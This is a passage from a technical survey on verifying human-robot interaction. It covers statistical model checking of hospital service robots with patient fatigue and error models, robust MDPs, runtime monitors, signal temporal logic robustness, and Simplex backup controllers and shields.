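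The Clopper-Pearson guarantee depends on the analyst fixing the number of runs in advance. If the analyst decides when to stop by looking at the results, the real confidence can be lower than the stated 95 per cent. It is safer to fix the number of runs at the number needed for the worst case, a success rate of one half.

An interval of ±0.05 is narrow enough to check whether a robot usually finishes its rounds on time, but far too wide for estimating the probability of a serious injury that happens once in 1,000 missions. Showing that the probability of such an injury is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs in which none occurs.

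### A patient who gets tired

Livia Lestingi, Mehrnoosh Askarpour, Marcello Bersani and Matteo Rossi have applied statistical model checking to robots in hospitals. Their 2020 paper, *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, starts with a patient who follows a robot along an endless corridor. The robot starts and stops at random, whatever the patient's condition. The probability that the patient passes out while the robot is moving was negligible for the first five minutes and rose above 90 per cent after two hours. The researchers concluded that the robot's controller should take fatigue into account.

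It does in the version by Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*. Fatigue F runs from 0, fully rested, to 1, exhausted, and follows these equations:

- F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀) e^(−λt) while walking
- F(t) = F₀ e^(−μt) while resting

F₀ is the fatigue at the start of the current walk or rest, t is the time since then, λ is the tiring rate and μ is the recovery rate. Fatigue never reaches 1 in the first equation, and the researchers' endurance times correspond to a fatigue of about 0.999. The controller tells the patient to stop when fatigue reaches 0.9 and lets them continue once it falls to 0.3.

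The patient can also act without instructions. At regular intervals, the simulator draws a random number, and if it exceeds a threshold, the patient starts or stops walking. The patient ignores each instruction from the controller with a fixed probability.

The mission requirement is that the patient reaches the doctor's office within a time limit. In temporal logic this is an "eventually" with a deadline, and the model checker estimates the probability that it holds. Three patients gave these results:

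| Patient | λ | μ | Walking speed | Time to exhaustion | Time limit | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 0.005 | 0.005 | 18 cm/s | 23 min | 300 s | 0.717 to 0.817 |
| Elderly, healthy | 0.008 | 0.0035 | 8 cm/s | 14 min | 300 s | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Severe respiratory disease | 0.025 | 0.001 | 5 cm/s | 4.6 min | 1,000 s | below 0.098 |

The first two intervals overlap slightly, so we can't conclude that the elderly patient does better than the young one. The third result is clear and follows from the recovery equation. Recovering from 0.9 to 0.3 takes ln 3 ÷ 0.001, or about 1,100 seconds, which is longer than the time limit. In a simulated run, this patient stopped after 200 seconds, rested until 1,200, and had to stop again at 1,400 before arriving. The mission fails because of the rule that protects the patient from exhaustion.

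Later versions cover six patterns of interaction. The person can follow the robot, lead it, wait for it to deliver something, race it to a medical kit, help it (by opening a door, for example) or work closely with it on a task such as giving medication. The designer describes a mission as a sequence of these patterns in a simple text format, and a program generates the automata. Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, collected 41 descriptions of real service robots. The patterns could express 24 of the 27 that involved mobile robots interacting with people.

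The same study shows how a designer might use the estimates. In one mission the robot served two patients and two doctors, and the frailer patient's expected peak fatigue was 0.60. The researchers changed the order so that this patient reached the waiting room first and had longer to recover before the second walk, which lowered the expected peak to 0.38.

### Adding human errors

The error generators described earlier ask whether a mistake can lead to a violation. Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, also start from Hollnagel's classification of errors, but they give each error a probability and estimate how much it lowers the chance of success. Their model has five kinds of error:

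- The person ignores an instruction. The controller repeats it at intervals, so the usual result is a delay.
- The person does something at the wrong moment, such as stopping halfway along a corridor.
- The person takes so long over a task that the robot gives up on them.
- The person has slowed down for safety, close to the robot for instance, and returns to full speed too early. The probability of having done so after t seconds is 1 − e^(−rt), where r is a rate the designer sets.
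- The person has a sudden medical emergency, which becomes more likely as fatigue rises. This is hardly an error, but it interrupts the mission in the same way.

The researchers chose time limits at which a model without errors would almost always succeed, with an estimate of 0.95 to 1. Ordinary error rates for everyone lowered this to about 80 per cent in two scenarios and 90 per cent in the third. They then made one person at a time more or less prone to particular errors:

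| Scenario | Change | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| One patient, one doctor | Ordinary error rates | about 80% |
| | Patient often ignores instructions | about 55% |
| | Patient is prone to medical emergencies | about 25% |
| Two patients, two doctors | Ordinary error rates | about 80% |
| | Doctor waiting for a delivery is busy | about 75% |
| | Frailer patient is prone to medical emergencies | just over 10% |

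A mission that only runs late also counts as a failure in these figures, so a 25 per cent success rate doesn't mean that three in four patients are harmed.

The effect of a doctor's weakness depended on the doctor's role. Being busy sharply reduced the chance of success when the doctor had to lead the robot, but hardly reduced it when the doctor was waiting for a delivery, because the robot adjusted its destination. Inexperience with robots did not affect the chance of success when the doctor led the robot, since a healthy person walks at about 1.4 metres per second and the robot's top speed is 0.26, so the two seldom got too close. When the doctor had to work beside the robot, inexperience cut the chance of success by more than 70 per cent. When the doctor raced the robot for a medical kit, any mistake by the doctor had little effect, because the robot then won the race and the mission continued.

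Lestingi and colleagues had no data on how often people make these errors around service robots, so they chose the rates arbitrarily. The percentages are therefore only illustrative, and so is any ranking of the errors, since a different choice of "high" rate could reverse it. The explanations are more reliable. For example, a slow robot rarely crowds a fast walker because of the difference in their speeds, whatever the error rates are.

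The full analysis took 39 experiments and about five hours of computing. Each result has a 95 per cent confidence interval, so about two of the 39 intervals can be expected to miss the true value for their model. A small difference between two bars on a chart therefore means little.

### Estimates against a real robot

Lestingi and colleagues tested their estimates with a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a university building. The people were virtual. They existed only in a simulation connected to the robot, and a researcher could step in to make them behave unpredictably. The team carried out 337 runs, which took about 64 hours including resets and recharging. These are the results for a task in which the robot leads a person from an office to a cupboard:

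| Time limit | Estimated success | Simulated runs | Observed success (110 real runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 s | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 29 | 0.950 ± 0.05 |
| 53 s | 0.859 ± 0.05 | 199 | 0.865 ± 0.06 |
| 50 s | 0.812 ± 0.05 | 250 | 0.800 ± 0.07 |
| 40 s | 0.433 ± 0.05 | 395 | 0.500 ± 0.10 |
| 34 s | 0.239 ± 0.05 | 296 | 0.252 ± 0.08 |

The largest gap, 6.7 percentage points, is at 40 seconds. The observed rate there lies just outside the estimated interval, although the two intervals overlap. Estimates of the remaining battery charge were off by at most about 0.6 percentage points. In another test, where the robot started with 0.8 per cent charge, the model predicted certain failure, and all 107 runs failed.

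This is strong evidence that the model describes the robot, its battery and its communications correctly. It provides very little evidence about the model's accuracy for people, because the scripts for the virtual humans came from the same automata that produced the estimates. If real patients stop twice as often as the model assumes, the simulated patients will still stop at the assumed rate, and the figures in the table will match just as closely. Lestingi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave experiments with real people to future work.

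### Relearning the person from observations

When estimates and observations disagree, the model of the person needs to be revised. In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi automate the revision with an extension of L*, the algorithm used in the previous section to extract a small automaton from a simulated driver. Their version also has to learn equations and probability distributions.

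For each sequence of actions in the recordings, the algorithm finds the type of fatigue curve that fits best. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the measured rates could come from a distribution it has already learned. For example, the recovery curves for sitting and standing have the same shape, but people recover faster when sitting, so the rates fail the test and the algorithm creates a new location. If it has too few recordings to decide, it waits for more. Like the original L*, it repeats the process until it finds no contradiction, here between the recordings and the automaton.

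The researchers trained it on 5,407 simulated missions in which people also ran, carried loads, sat down or worked in uncomfortable rooms. After 37 minutes it produced a model with five times as many locations as the original. They then tested both models on new missions:

| Mission | Time limit | Original estimate | Estimate after learning | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, one doctor (first version) | 600 s | 95.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
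| One patient, one doctor (second version) | 580 s | 95.0% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Two patients, two doctors | 1,500 s | 93.7% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Two robots (first outcome of a race) | 1,200 s | 95.0% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| Two robots (second outcome) | 1,200 s | 91.2% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

The original model was too optimistic in every case, by up to 21 points. After learning, the error was at most 6 points, and the model was sometimes too pessimistic. Fatigue estimates improved for 11 of the 14 people, and the other three were doctors whose fatigue was low anyway. The larger model took longer to check, up to 92 minutes compared with 32.

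These observations are only partly from the field. The training data came from automated avatars. In the tests, a person controlled the avatars, and the fatigue signals came from real physical trials. The result shows the algorithm can recover behaviour that the first model left out, provided the recordings contain it. The algorithm doesn't yet learn how often people choose each action, but the researchers plan to add this.

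*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) takes the opposite approach. The structure of the model stays fixed, and the robot uses Bayesian learning to update the probabilities while it works. The model checker doesn't have to run again after every update because the answer is computed in advance as a formula. As a simple illustration, suppose a person refuses help with probability q and the robot may ask twice. If the refusals are independent, the chance of acceptance is 1 − q². When observations raise q from 0.2 to 0.4, the robot puts the new value into the formula, and the chance falls from 96 to 84 per cent. The formula cannot help if the person starts doing something the model doesn't contain, but Lestingi and colleagues' algorithm handles that case.

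### Hazard analysis and the handover study

Research on verifying robots was already broad when Matt Luckcuck and colleagues surveyed more than 60 papers in 2019. Newer surveys include a systematic review of robot testing and verification by Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz and a 2026 survey of human-robot teaming by Singh, Rantanen and Heard, both of which Rashid cites. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, many methods still treat people as a source of change in the environment and have the robot replan when something changes. Two other lines of work give the person a larger role and are useful to compare with the hospital studies.

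The first is SAFER-HRC, a method that Askarpour, Federico Vicentini and colleagues developed for factory cells in which a person and a robot arm share a task. It starts from hazards rather than missions. According to Lestingi and colleagues, analysts write the robot, the person and the task as formulas in a temporal logic called TRIO, then search for situations in which the person could get hurt and assess how severe each one is. The overall risk must stay below a threshold. If it doesn't, the designer can add a protective measure and check again. A 2019 extension added human errors but did not model why people make them.

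Such a search can find a dangerous combination however rarely it occurs, for example a worker reaching for a dropped part just as the arm returns. A few hundred random simulations would probably miss it. But a list of hazards would not have shown that the patient with respiratory disease needs 18 minutes to recover between walks, because the mission fails without anything dangerous happening to that patient.

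In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) study BERT 2, a robot that hands objects to a person in a manufacturing task. They check it with the probabilistic model checker PRISM, simulation-based testing, and experiments on the real robot. The handover is small enough for PRISM to check every sequence of events in a simplified model. The simulator adds movement and geometry, and the test program records how much of the robot's behaviour the tests have covered. Only the physical experiments include a real hand and real sensors.

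The researchers first compared the first two methods on a single requirement, the share of handovers that succeed. They chose it because many kinds of event, including unforeseen ones, could affect it. If PRISM predicted 97 per cent and the simulator 80, at least one model would be wrong, and the team could look for the cause before paying for experiments. This is a better test than the one in the hospital studies as long as the two models are built separately. If both contain the same false assumption about people, their predictions will agree and only the experiment can reveal the error.

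Webster and colleagues concentrated on a typical case in which the person knows the robot reasonably well and wants the handover to succeed. Even their experiment therefore does not cover the inattentive patients and hurried doctors who worsened outcomes so much in Lestingi and colleagues' simulations.

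## What a design-time guarantee covers and where it stops

Every design-time result so far has the form "if the person stays within assumption A, the system satisfies guarantee G." In the cruise control example, A was that the driver follows the modelled task and checks the indicator light, and G was that the car never enters the intersection on a red light. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* points out that the guarantee no longer holds once the input violates the assumption.

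"If A, then G" is also true whenever the assumption A is false, which can cause trouble when a program constructs the controller. Suppose A is the assumption that people keep their hands out of the robot's half of the table. A robot that leaves parts where people have to reach into its half makes A false, so it satisfies the formula however badly it behaves afterwards. Designers therefore have to check that the robot cannot satisfy the formula by making people break the assumption.

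A strong assumption about human behavior makes the proof easier but covers fewer people, while a very weak one may leave no controller that works. *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) notes that treating everything uncontrollable as an adversary often prevents the program from finding a correct controller. Its method instead computes guidelines that restrict the person as little as possible while still letting the machine maintain safety. The guidelines express the assumption as instructions a person can read, but the proof cannot ensure that anyone follows them.

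### Three strengths of guarantee

Design-time methods establish G with three different strengths:

| Strength | What the result states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True on every path | G holds on every path that A allows | The redesigned radiation machine with up to four operator errors |
| Probability bound | G has probability at least p, whatever the person does within A | The game between a robot and a pedestrian by Junges and colleagues |
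| Statistical estimate | In one fully specified model, G has a probability within ε of the estimate, with a stated confidence | The hospital robots of Lestingi and colleagues |

The confidence attached to an estimate accounts only for random variation between simulation runs. A million more runs would bring the estimate closer to the model's probability of success, but would not correct any difference between that probability and a real patient's.

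The three also differ in what engineers can learn from a failure in the field. If a system fails even once after a proof that it is safe on every path, either the person broke the assumption or the model of the machine is wrong. If the proof instead gave a 99 per cent probability of success, one failure in a hundred missions is expected, and engineers would need many more missions to find out if the true figure were 97 per cent.

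### How a small error spreads

Suppose an operator has to respond to a series of warning signals and misses each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one of n signals is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Signals | q = 1% | q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

An error of one percentage point in the human model becomes an error of about 24 points in the result for 50 signals. The model checker's arithmetic is exact in both columns, so the analyst cannot detect the error from its output. Testing the operator might not reveal it either. An operator who misses 2 per cent of signals has a 40 per cent chance of missing at most one in a test of 100, which would give an observed miss rate of 1 per cent or less.

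Assuming that errors are independent can distort the result as much as using the wrong error rate. If an operator misses no signals on nine shifts out of ten and 10 per cent of signals on the tenth, the average miss rate is still 1 per cent. But because the misses cluster, the chance of at least one miss in a shift of 50 signals is 0.10, compared with 0.39 under independence. If the dangerous event is missing two particular signals in succession, clustering instead raises its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. An analyst therefore cannot make the model safe just by assuming independence and rounding the error rate up a little.

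### Allowing for wrong numbers

A robust MDP replaces exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game in which an adversary called nature picks the probabilities from this set. For the chance of reaching a goal, the update from the previous section on games becomes

xₖ(s) = max over a of [ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′) ]

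Here U(s, a) is the set of distributions that the analyst allows after action a in state s. The machine picks the action that gives the best result under its worst distribution in U(s, a).

In an interval MDP, U(s, a) is defined by lower and upper bounds on each transition probability, and the probabilities must sum to 1. If the analyst gives the operator's miss rate as 1 to 2 per cent, the worst case is 2 per cent at every signal, and the checker computes a 64 per cent chance of at least one miss. This is an upper bound for every rate in the range, provided the misses are independent.

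This protection makes the machine more cautious, sometimes far more than the uncertainty justifies. Suppose an operator turns left at every fork with the same unknown probability t, between 0.2 and 0.8, and the drone gets lost only if the operator goes left at one fork and right at the next. The cha­nce of getting lost is t × (1 − t), which is never more than 0.25. But an interval MDP allows the probability to differ between forks. Its worst case is an operator who has an 80 per cent chance of going left at the first fork and an 80 per cent chance of going right at the second, so the reported risk is 0.64.

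Rectangularity is the property that lets nature choose separately in each state. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, explain that it keeps robust MDPs tractable, though researchers criticise it as too conservative. They also give a new proof that the general problem without rectangularity is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely.

The driving-simulator study by Sadigh and colleagues shows the same trade-off with real data. They estimated the chance that a driver would leave the road in three ways. Treating the recorded frequencies as exact probabilities gave estimates they considered potentially too optimistic. Putting an interval around each frequency raised the estimate substantially and risked being too conservative. As a compromise, they allowed only distributions that make the recorded counts reasonably likely, which excludes many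 of the extreme combinations that separate intervals permit.

Verification can also allow a margin of error in a learned reward. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) consider a self-driving car that changes lanes because its model predicts the driver beside it will make room. They assume the driver's true reward for any manoeuvre differs from the learned reward by less than δ, and look for a manoeuvre that leads to a collision.

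It is provably enough to search the manoeuvres whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best one, which avoids the infeasible task of trying every possible reward function. The learned reward may be up to δ too low for the dangerous manoeuvre and up to δ too high for the predicted one, which gives the factor of 2. In two simulated driving scenarios, collisions became possible at δ = 0.11 in the first and δ = 0.025 in the second, so the second plan tolerates less than a quarter as much error as the first.

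These thresholds are of little use without an estimate of how wrong the learned reward is. The method gets this estimate by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer and comparing their answers with the model's scores. The researchers acknowledge that what people say they prefer may differ from how they drive. The margin covers a driver who cares about a factor the model omits, as long as that factor changes the reward by less than δ.

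### Errors that a range does not cover

A wider range for the miss rate covers an operator who overlooks more signals than expected, but not one who switches the alarm off for the whole shift, unless the model contains that action. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines interval MDPs in a way that allows a lower bound of zero, so an analyst can include an action that nobody has yet taken, but only if someone thinks of it.

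Another omission is the limit on what the machine can observe. Hajnorouzi and colleagues point out that existing methods of solving games like theirs usually assume the controller can see the full state, including the driver's state of mind. A real car can only infer inattention from weak evidence such as gaze, so a strategy that depends on knowing whether the driver is attentive may be impossible to carry out.

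Wang and Pinto compared what formal human models can represent. Their table has twelve entries, some covering several studies. Five handle timing, three handle what the operator knows or believes, and only one handles probability. None combines timing with belief, although many dangerous situations involve both, such as a pilot who misunderstands the autopilot and has ten seconds to correct the misunderstanding. The table understates the work on probability, because the survey lists Feng and colleagues' probabilistic model of a drone operator under simulation models.

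Belief is difficult to formalise because standard logics of knowledge assume that people know every logical consequence of what they know, and pilots do not. One of the three models in that group did reproduce the official finding on Air France flight 447, that just before the crash the pilots did not believe any of the signals on their displays.

Workload has no commonly accepted formal definition, and the workload of two simultaneous tasks is hard to calculate from the workload of each. Wang and Pinto also cite evidence that too little work can degrade performance, perhaps through boredom. The drone model, whose numbers were invented, excludes this effect because its operator is never more accurate under high workload than under low.

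People may also behave differently once they know the machine. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* observes that operators become less cautious with familiarity, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles. Some changes happen within a day, while others take months. Wang and Pinto describe a related effect, in which people overlook more of an automated system's failures when it is more reliable.

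If operators miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, this can cancel out an engineering improvement. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator misses 1 per cent of the failures, so there is one undetected failure in 100,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable. If the operator, who now hardly ever sees a failure, misses 10 per cent of them, the rate of undetected failures stays the same, but a proof that assumed the old miss rate would show a tenfold improvement.

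Differences between people are a problem even when each person's behavior stays the same. Sadigh and colleagues' driving study reports results for three people on the same stretch of road. One often ended up in the left lane while the other two mostly kept right, and one rarely braked while the other two braked often. Distraction also affected them to different degrees. A model of their average behavior would describe none of them, and an interval wide enough to cover all three would make the car unnecessarily cautious with each.

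### Checking the human model against people

Bolton and colleagues warn that if the model is invalid, verification may report problems the real system does not have or miss problems it does have. False alarms are easier to deal with because a counterexample is a specific list of steps. A team can recreate the situation in a simulator and see whether any operators do what the model predicts. There is no comparable test for a proof, because it is a claim about everything people might do.

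Researchers have only partly tested human models against real behaviour. The virtual-walking model predicted real people's steps, and some of the errors generated for the Apache crew matched real incidents. But Hajnorouzi and colleagues modified a simulated driver that earlier research had validated, and the hospital robot's patients were virtual.

None of these studies computed the probability that people and machine would succeed together and then measured it with ordinary users. Such a test would need about 300 missions without a failure just to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 300 for each group if novices and experts behave differently.

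### The case for proving things early

Design-time proof is still worthwhile despite these limits, because it finds faults while they are cheap to fix. Adding an indicator light to the car meant changing a model during design, but could mean a recall once the car is on sale.

Exhaustive search also covers sequences too rare to appear in a user study, such as the wrong key press followed by a quick correction on the radiation machine. It needs no training data either. Campos and Harrison worked from a manual and a simulation of an infusion pump, and could have done the same before any nurse had used one.

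Some proofs assume almost nothing about the user. The syringe pump's screens remain reachable whichever buttons the user presses, so the proof covers novices, experts and people who have changed their habits. Engineers can use counterexamples to redesign a system so that other requirements also hold with fewer assumptions about the user. For example, the redesign of the radiation machine removed the need to assume that the operator never presses X instead of E.

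### Watching the assumption

Where engineers cannot remove an assumption, they can check it while the system runs. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, construct a controller for a partly self-driving car together with a monitor for the assumptions behind its proof. If one fails, the car asks the driver to take over. They set four criteria:

- Monitoring: the controller decides whether it needs the driver from past and current information, without relying on predictions.
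- Minimal intervention: it calls the driver only when necessary, taking into account both the chance of a failure and the cost of having the driver take control.
- Prescience: it alerts the driver at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T represents the driver's response time.
- Conditional correctness: it operates correctly until the alert and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

The method begins with a specification that no controller can satisfy in every case, because other road users could force a violation:

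1. The program computes a counterstrategy, which is a plan by which the other road users can force the violation, and represents it as a graph.
2. It removes the states from which a failure is fewer than T steps away, since an alert there would come too late.
3. In the remaining graph, it finds the cheapest set of moves to forbid so that no route leads to a failure.
4. It turns each forbidden move into an assumption of the form G (a ⇒ not X b), where X means "in the next step". In words, whenever situation a occurs, the others do not do b next.
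5. It constructs a controller that is correct under these assumptions, and a monitor that alerts the driver when one of them fails.

In their example, car A has to keep car B in sight on a two-lane road divided into numbered squares, odd in one lane and even in the other. Car A can see two squares ahead if nothing is in the way. Car C can pull up beside car A and block both its view and its path.

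With T = 1, the program produces three assumptions, all for the situation in which A is on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1. In the next step, B and C must not be on squares 8 and 5, 6 and 3, or 6 and 5, respectively. In all three cases, C is coming up in the other lane. If any of them occurs, the monitor alerts the driver at least one step before A could lose sight of B.

One step may be far too short for a real driver to react. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so if a step lasted half a second, T would have to be 5 for the slowest drivers. The model also puts no limits on what the driver does after the handover, so the proof guarantees time to respond, but not that the driver will respond well.

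Li and colleagues consider it unsafe to let the automation override the driver, because the environment is hard to model fully. Hajnorouzi and colleagues' controller, by contrast, brakes against the driver's wishes when the risk is high. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) notes that calling a human is an option only in some settings, but considers it more widely useful to check whether the environment is actually following the counterstrategy. This check avoids alarms when other road users could in theory cause a failure but are behaving normally.

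The assumptions in the car example concern other vehicles, but a monitor could also check assumptions about the person. How quickly it can detect a violation depends on the form of the assumption. A single observation is enough if A forbids an action, but not if A is that the operator misses 1 per cent of signals. For that assumption, a monitor that raises an alarm at 16 misses in 1,000 signals has about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 85 per cent chance of detecting that the miss rate has doubled. At 50 signals a shift, collecting 1,000 signals takes 20 shifts.

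A monitor can also adjust the assumption gradually. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the robot estimates during the interaction how closely a person is following its model of human behavior. The estimate determines which human actions the safety check considers, so the robot can be less cautious with people who behave as predicted. On real traffic data, the monitor was less conservative than traditional methods.

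Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues make runtime monitoring central to safety in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, a June 2026 research agenda on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. They argue that human behaviour is "difficult to enumerate exhaustively" before deployment, so testing and verification can give only partial guarantees under bounded assumptions. They propose checking those assumptions throughout operation and, when one fails, restricting where the system operates, reducing its autonomy, asking a person for help or switching to a more conservative controller.

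The agenda presents no experiments, and some of its proposals, such as estimating an operator's mental state from brain signals, would add uncertain measurements. A simpler proposal is that developers publish each system's operating assumptions, known limits and fallback behaviour. The people who deploy the system would then know which conditions the proof depends on and which of those a monitor checks.

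## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the main controller. At every step it reads measurements, checks them against a formal specification and outputs a verdict. Designers decide separately how the system responds to a bad verdict. The monitor may just sound an alarm, or it may slow the machine, block an action or hand control to a backup controller.

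### What a monitor reads and how fast it runs

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a monitor for autonomous aircraft taxiing, the phase in which the Global Hawk left the runway. A neural network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error in degrees. The monitor, R2U2, runs in parallel and reads the aircraft's ordinary signals, the network's outputs and data from more trustworthy sources, such as a redundant sensor or the pilot's inputs. It returns yes-or-no verdicts and can also return probabilities.

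One requirement is meant to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than ten seconds:

G ( |heading error| > 10° U[0 s, 9 s] |heading error| ≤ 8° )

The brackets after U set the time limit. As printed, the formula is stricter than its description. At a heading error of 9 degrees, neither side of the "until" is true, so the formula fails at once. The formula G (|heading error| > 10° ⇒ F[0 s, 9 s] |heading error| ≤ 8°) matches the description better. A monitor checks whatever formula the engineers give it, so a slip like this would cause false alarms on a live system.

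R2U2 typically produces a result once or ten times a second. That may suit a slowly taxiing aircraft, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres between checks at ten per second, and 1.6 metres at one per second. Controllers for robot arms can run much faster, and one discussed below runs 500 times a second.

According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, safety standards require engineers to use the software's worst-case execution time, not its average, when they calculate how quickly a robot reacts. A monitor can also run out of memory and crash just when the system needs it. Schwenger (2019), in *Let's not Trust Experience Blindly*, therefore gives the specification language RTLola an evaluation algorithm with fixed limits on time and memory.

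### What a finite observation can settle

A monitor has only a finite record of what has happened, while a temporal-logic formula may concern an endless future. The monitor can therefore report that the formula is violated or satisfied only if nothing that happens later could change that verdict. Otherwise, the correct verdict is "undecided".

This is why a single bad reading can refute "always", while "eventually" can be refuted only once a deadline has passed. For a robot that delivers parts, a monitor can reach these verdicts:

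| Requirement | Can a monitor prove a violation? | Can it prove success? |
|---|---|---|
| Always below 1 m/s | Yes | No |
| Eventually delivers the part | No | Yes |
| Delivers the part within 60 s | Yes | Yes |
| Eventually answers every request | No | No |
| Answers every request within 5 s | Yes | No |

Under the usual definition, a requirement is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. The requirement that a robot eventually answer every request is not monitorable, because after any finite record the robot could go on to answer everything or ignore some request forever. Adding a five-second limit for each answer makes the requirement monitorable but also stricter, because a robot that answers after six seconds now fails.

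### Signal temporal logic and the robustness degree

A plain verdict does not distinguish a robot that kept 2 metres away from one that missed a person by a centimetre. Signal temporal logic (STL), the logic with time limits that engineers use for measured quantities, therefore also has a robustness degree, a number that is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Its size is the margin. Writing ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of formula φ at time t, the rules are:

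- ρ(x > c, t) = x(t) − c
- ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ and ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(φ or ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all times t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times

"Always" takes the minimum over time because one bad moment breaks it, while "eventually" is satisfied by a single good moment and so takes the maximum.

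Take the requirement that the distance between a robot and a person stays above 0.5 metres for the next three steps, written G[1,3] (distance > 0.5), and this short trace:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Distance − 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

At step 0 the robustness is min(0.4, 0.2, 0.1) = 0.1, so the requirement holds with a margin of 10 centimetres. At step 1 the robustness is min(0.2, 0.1, −0.1) = −0.1, so the requirement fails by 10 centimetres.

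The margin also shows how large sensor errors can be before they might change the verdict. Both verdicts hold if every reading is off by less than 0.1 metres, but neither is reliable if the sensor can be off by 0.15 metres. Margins are harder to interpret when a formula combines different quantities, because the minimum of 0.1 metres and 0.05 metres per second has no physical meaning. Engineers have to rescale such quantities first.

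The example also shows a problem with timing. The monitor cannot compute the value for step 0 until step 3, when the last of the three readings arrives. By the time it detects the violation at step 4, the person is already too close. One remedy is to monitor forecasts as well as measurements. Another is to set the threshold far enough out that the machine has time to react.

### Handing control to a backup

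Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a way to keep the system safe. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a capable controller that has not been proved safe normally runs the machine. A switch gives control to a simple backup controller, which engineers have proved safe, early enough for the machine to recover.

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a fixed barrier at no more than 1 metre per second, and the backup controller brakes it at 2.5 metres per second squared. Braking from full speed takes 0.2 metres. If the switch checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and braking starts immediately, the arm can travel another 0.1 metres before the next check. The switch therefore has to hand control to the backup at the first check where the distance is 0.3 metres or less.

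Engineers call the states from which the backup can keep the system safe "recoverable". They have to prove two things:

1. From any recoverable state, the backup keeps the system safe.
2. Whenever the switch leaves the main controller in charge, nothing that controller can do before the next check takes the system out of the recoverable states.

Neither proof depends on how the main controller makes its decisions, so the controller can be a neural network, and engineers can retrain it without redoing the proofs.

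The taxiing aircraft in He et al. has the same structure, based on an industry standard for runtime assurance, but they call the backup only "potentially verified". The backup can estimate the aircraft's position from its speed and heading, or it can stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. It is difficult to choose when to switch to the backup. Of the simulated runs from different starting positions, almost none stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. A 30-foot limit would trigger the backup on nearly every run, but a loose limit might let the aircraft leave the runway before the backup takes over.

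### Blocking single actions

A shield checks each action the controller proposes, allowing safe actions and replacing unsafe ones. The controller still proposes the next action, even after a replacement. In Simplex, the backup controller instead takes over completely until the switch returns control to the main controller.

Engineers can compute the safe actions in advance by solving a game between the machine and the person. An action is safe if, whatever the person does next, the machine still has a safe action available. For example, if a mobile robot can move forward, wait or reverse, the shield might forbid only moving forward because the person could step into the same space. The robot can still continue other parts of its task. However, the shield needs a model of what follows every action, whereas Simplex needs to predict in detail only what the backup controller will do and can put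 a simple limit on the main controller.

Shields can also adjust continuous commands, such as the acceleration of a robot arm. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a number h for this. It is the smallest distance they predict between person and robot during an emergency stop, minus the minimum allowed distance. The controller, which runs 500 times a second, may choose only accelerations for which

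rate of change of h ≥ −γh

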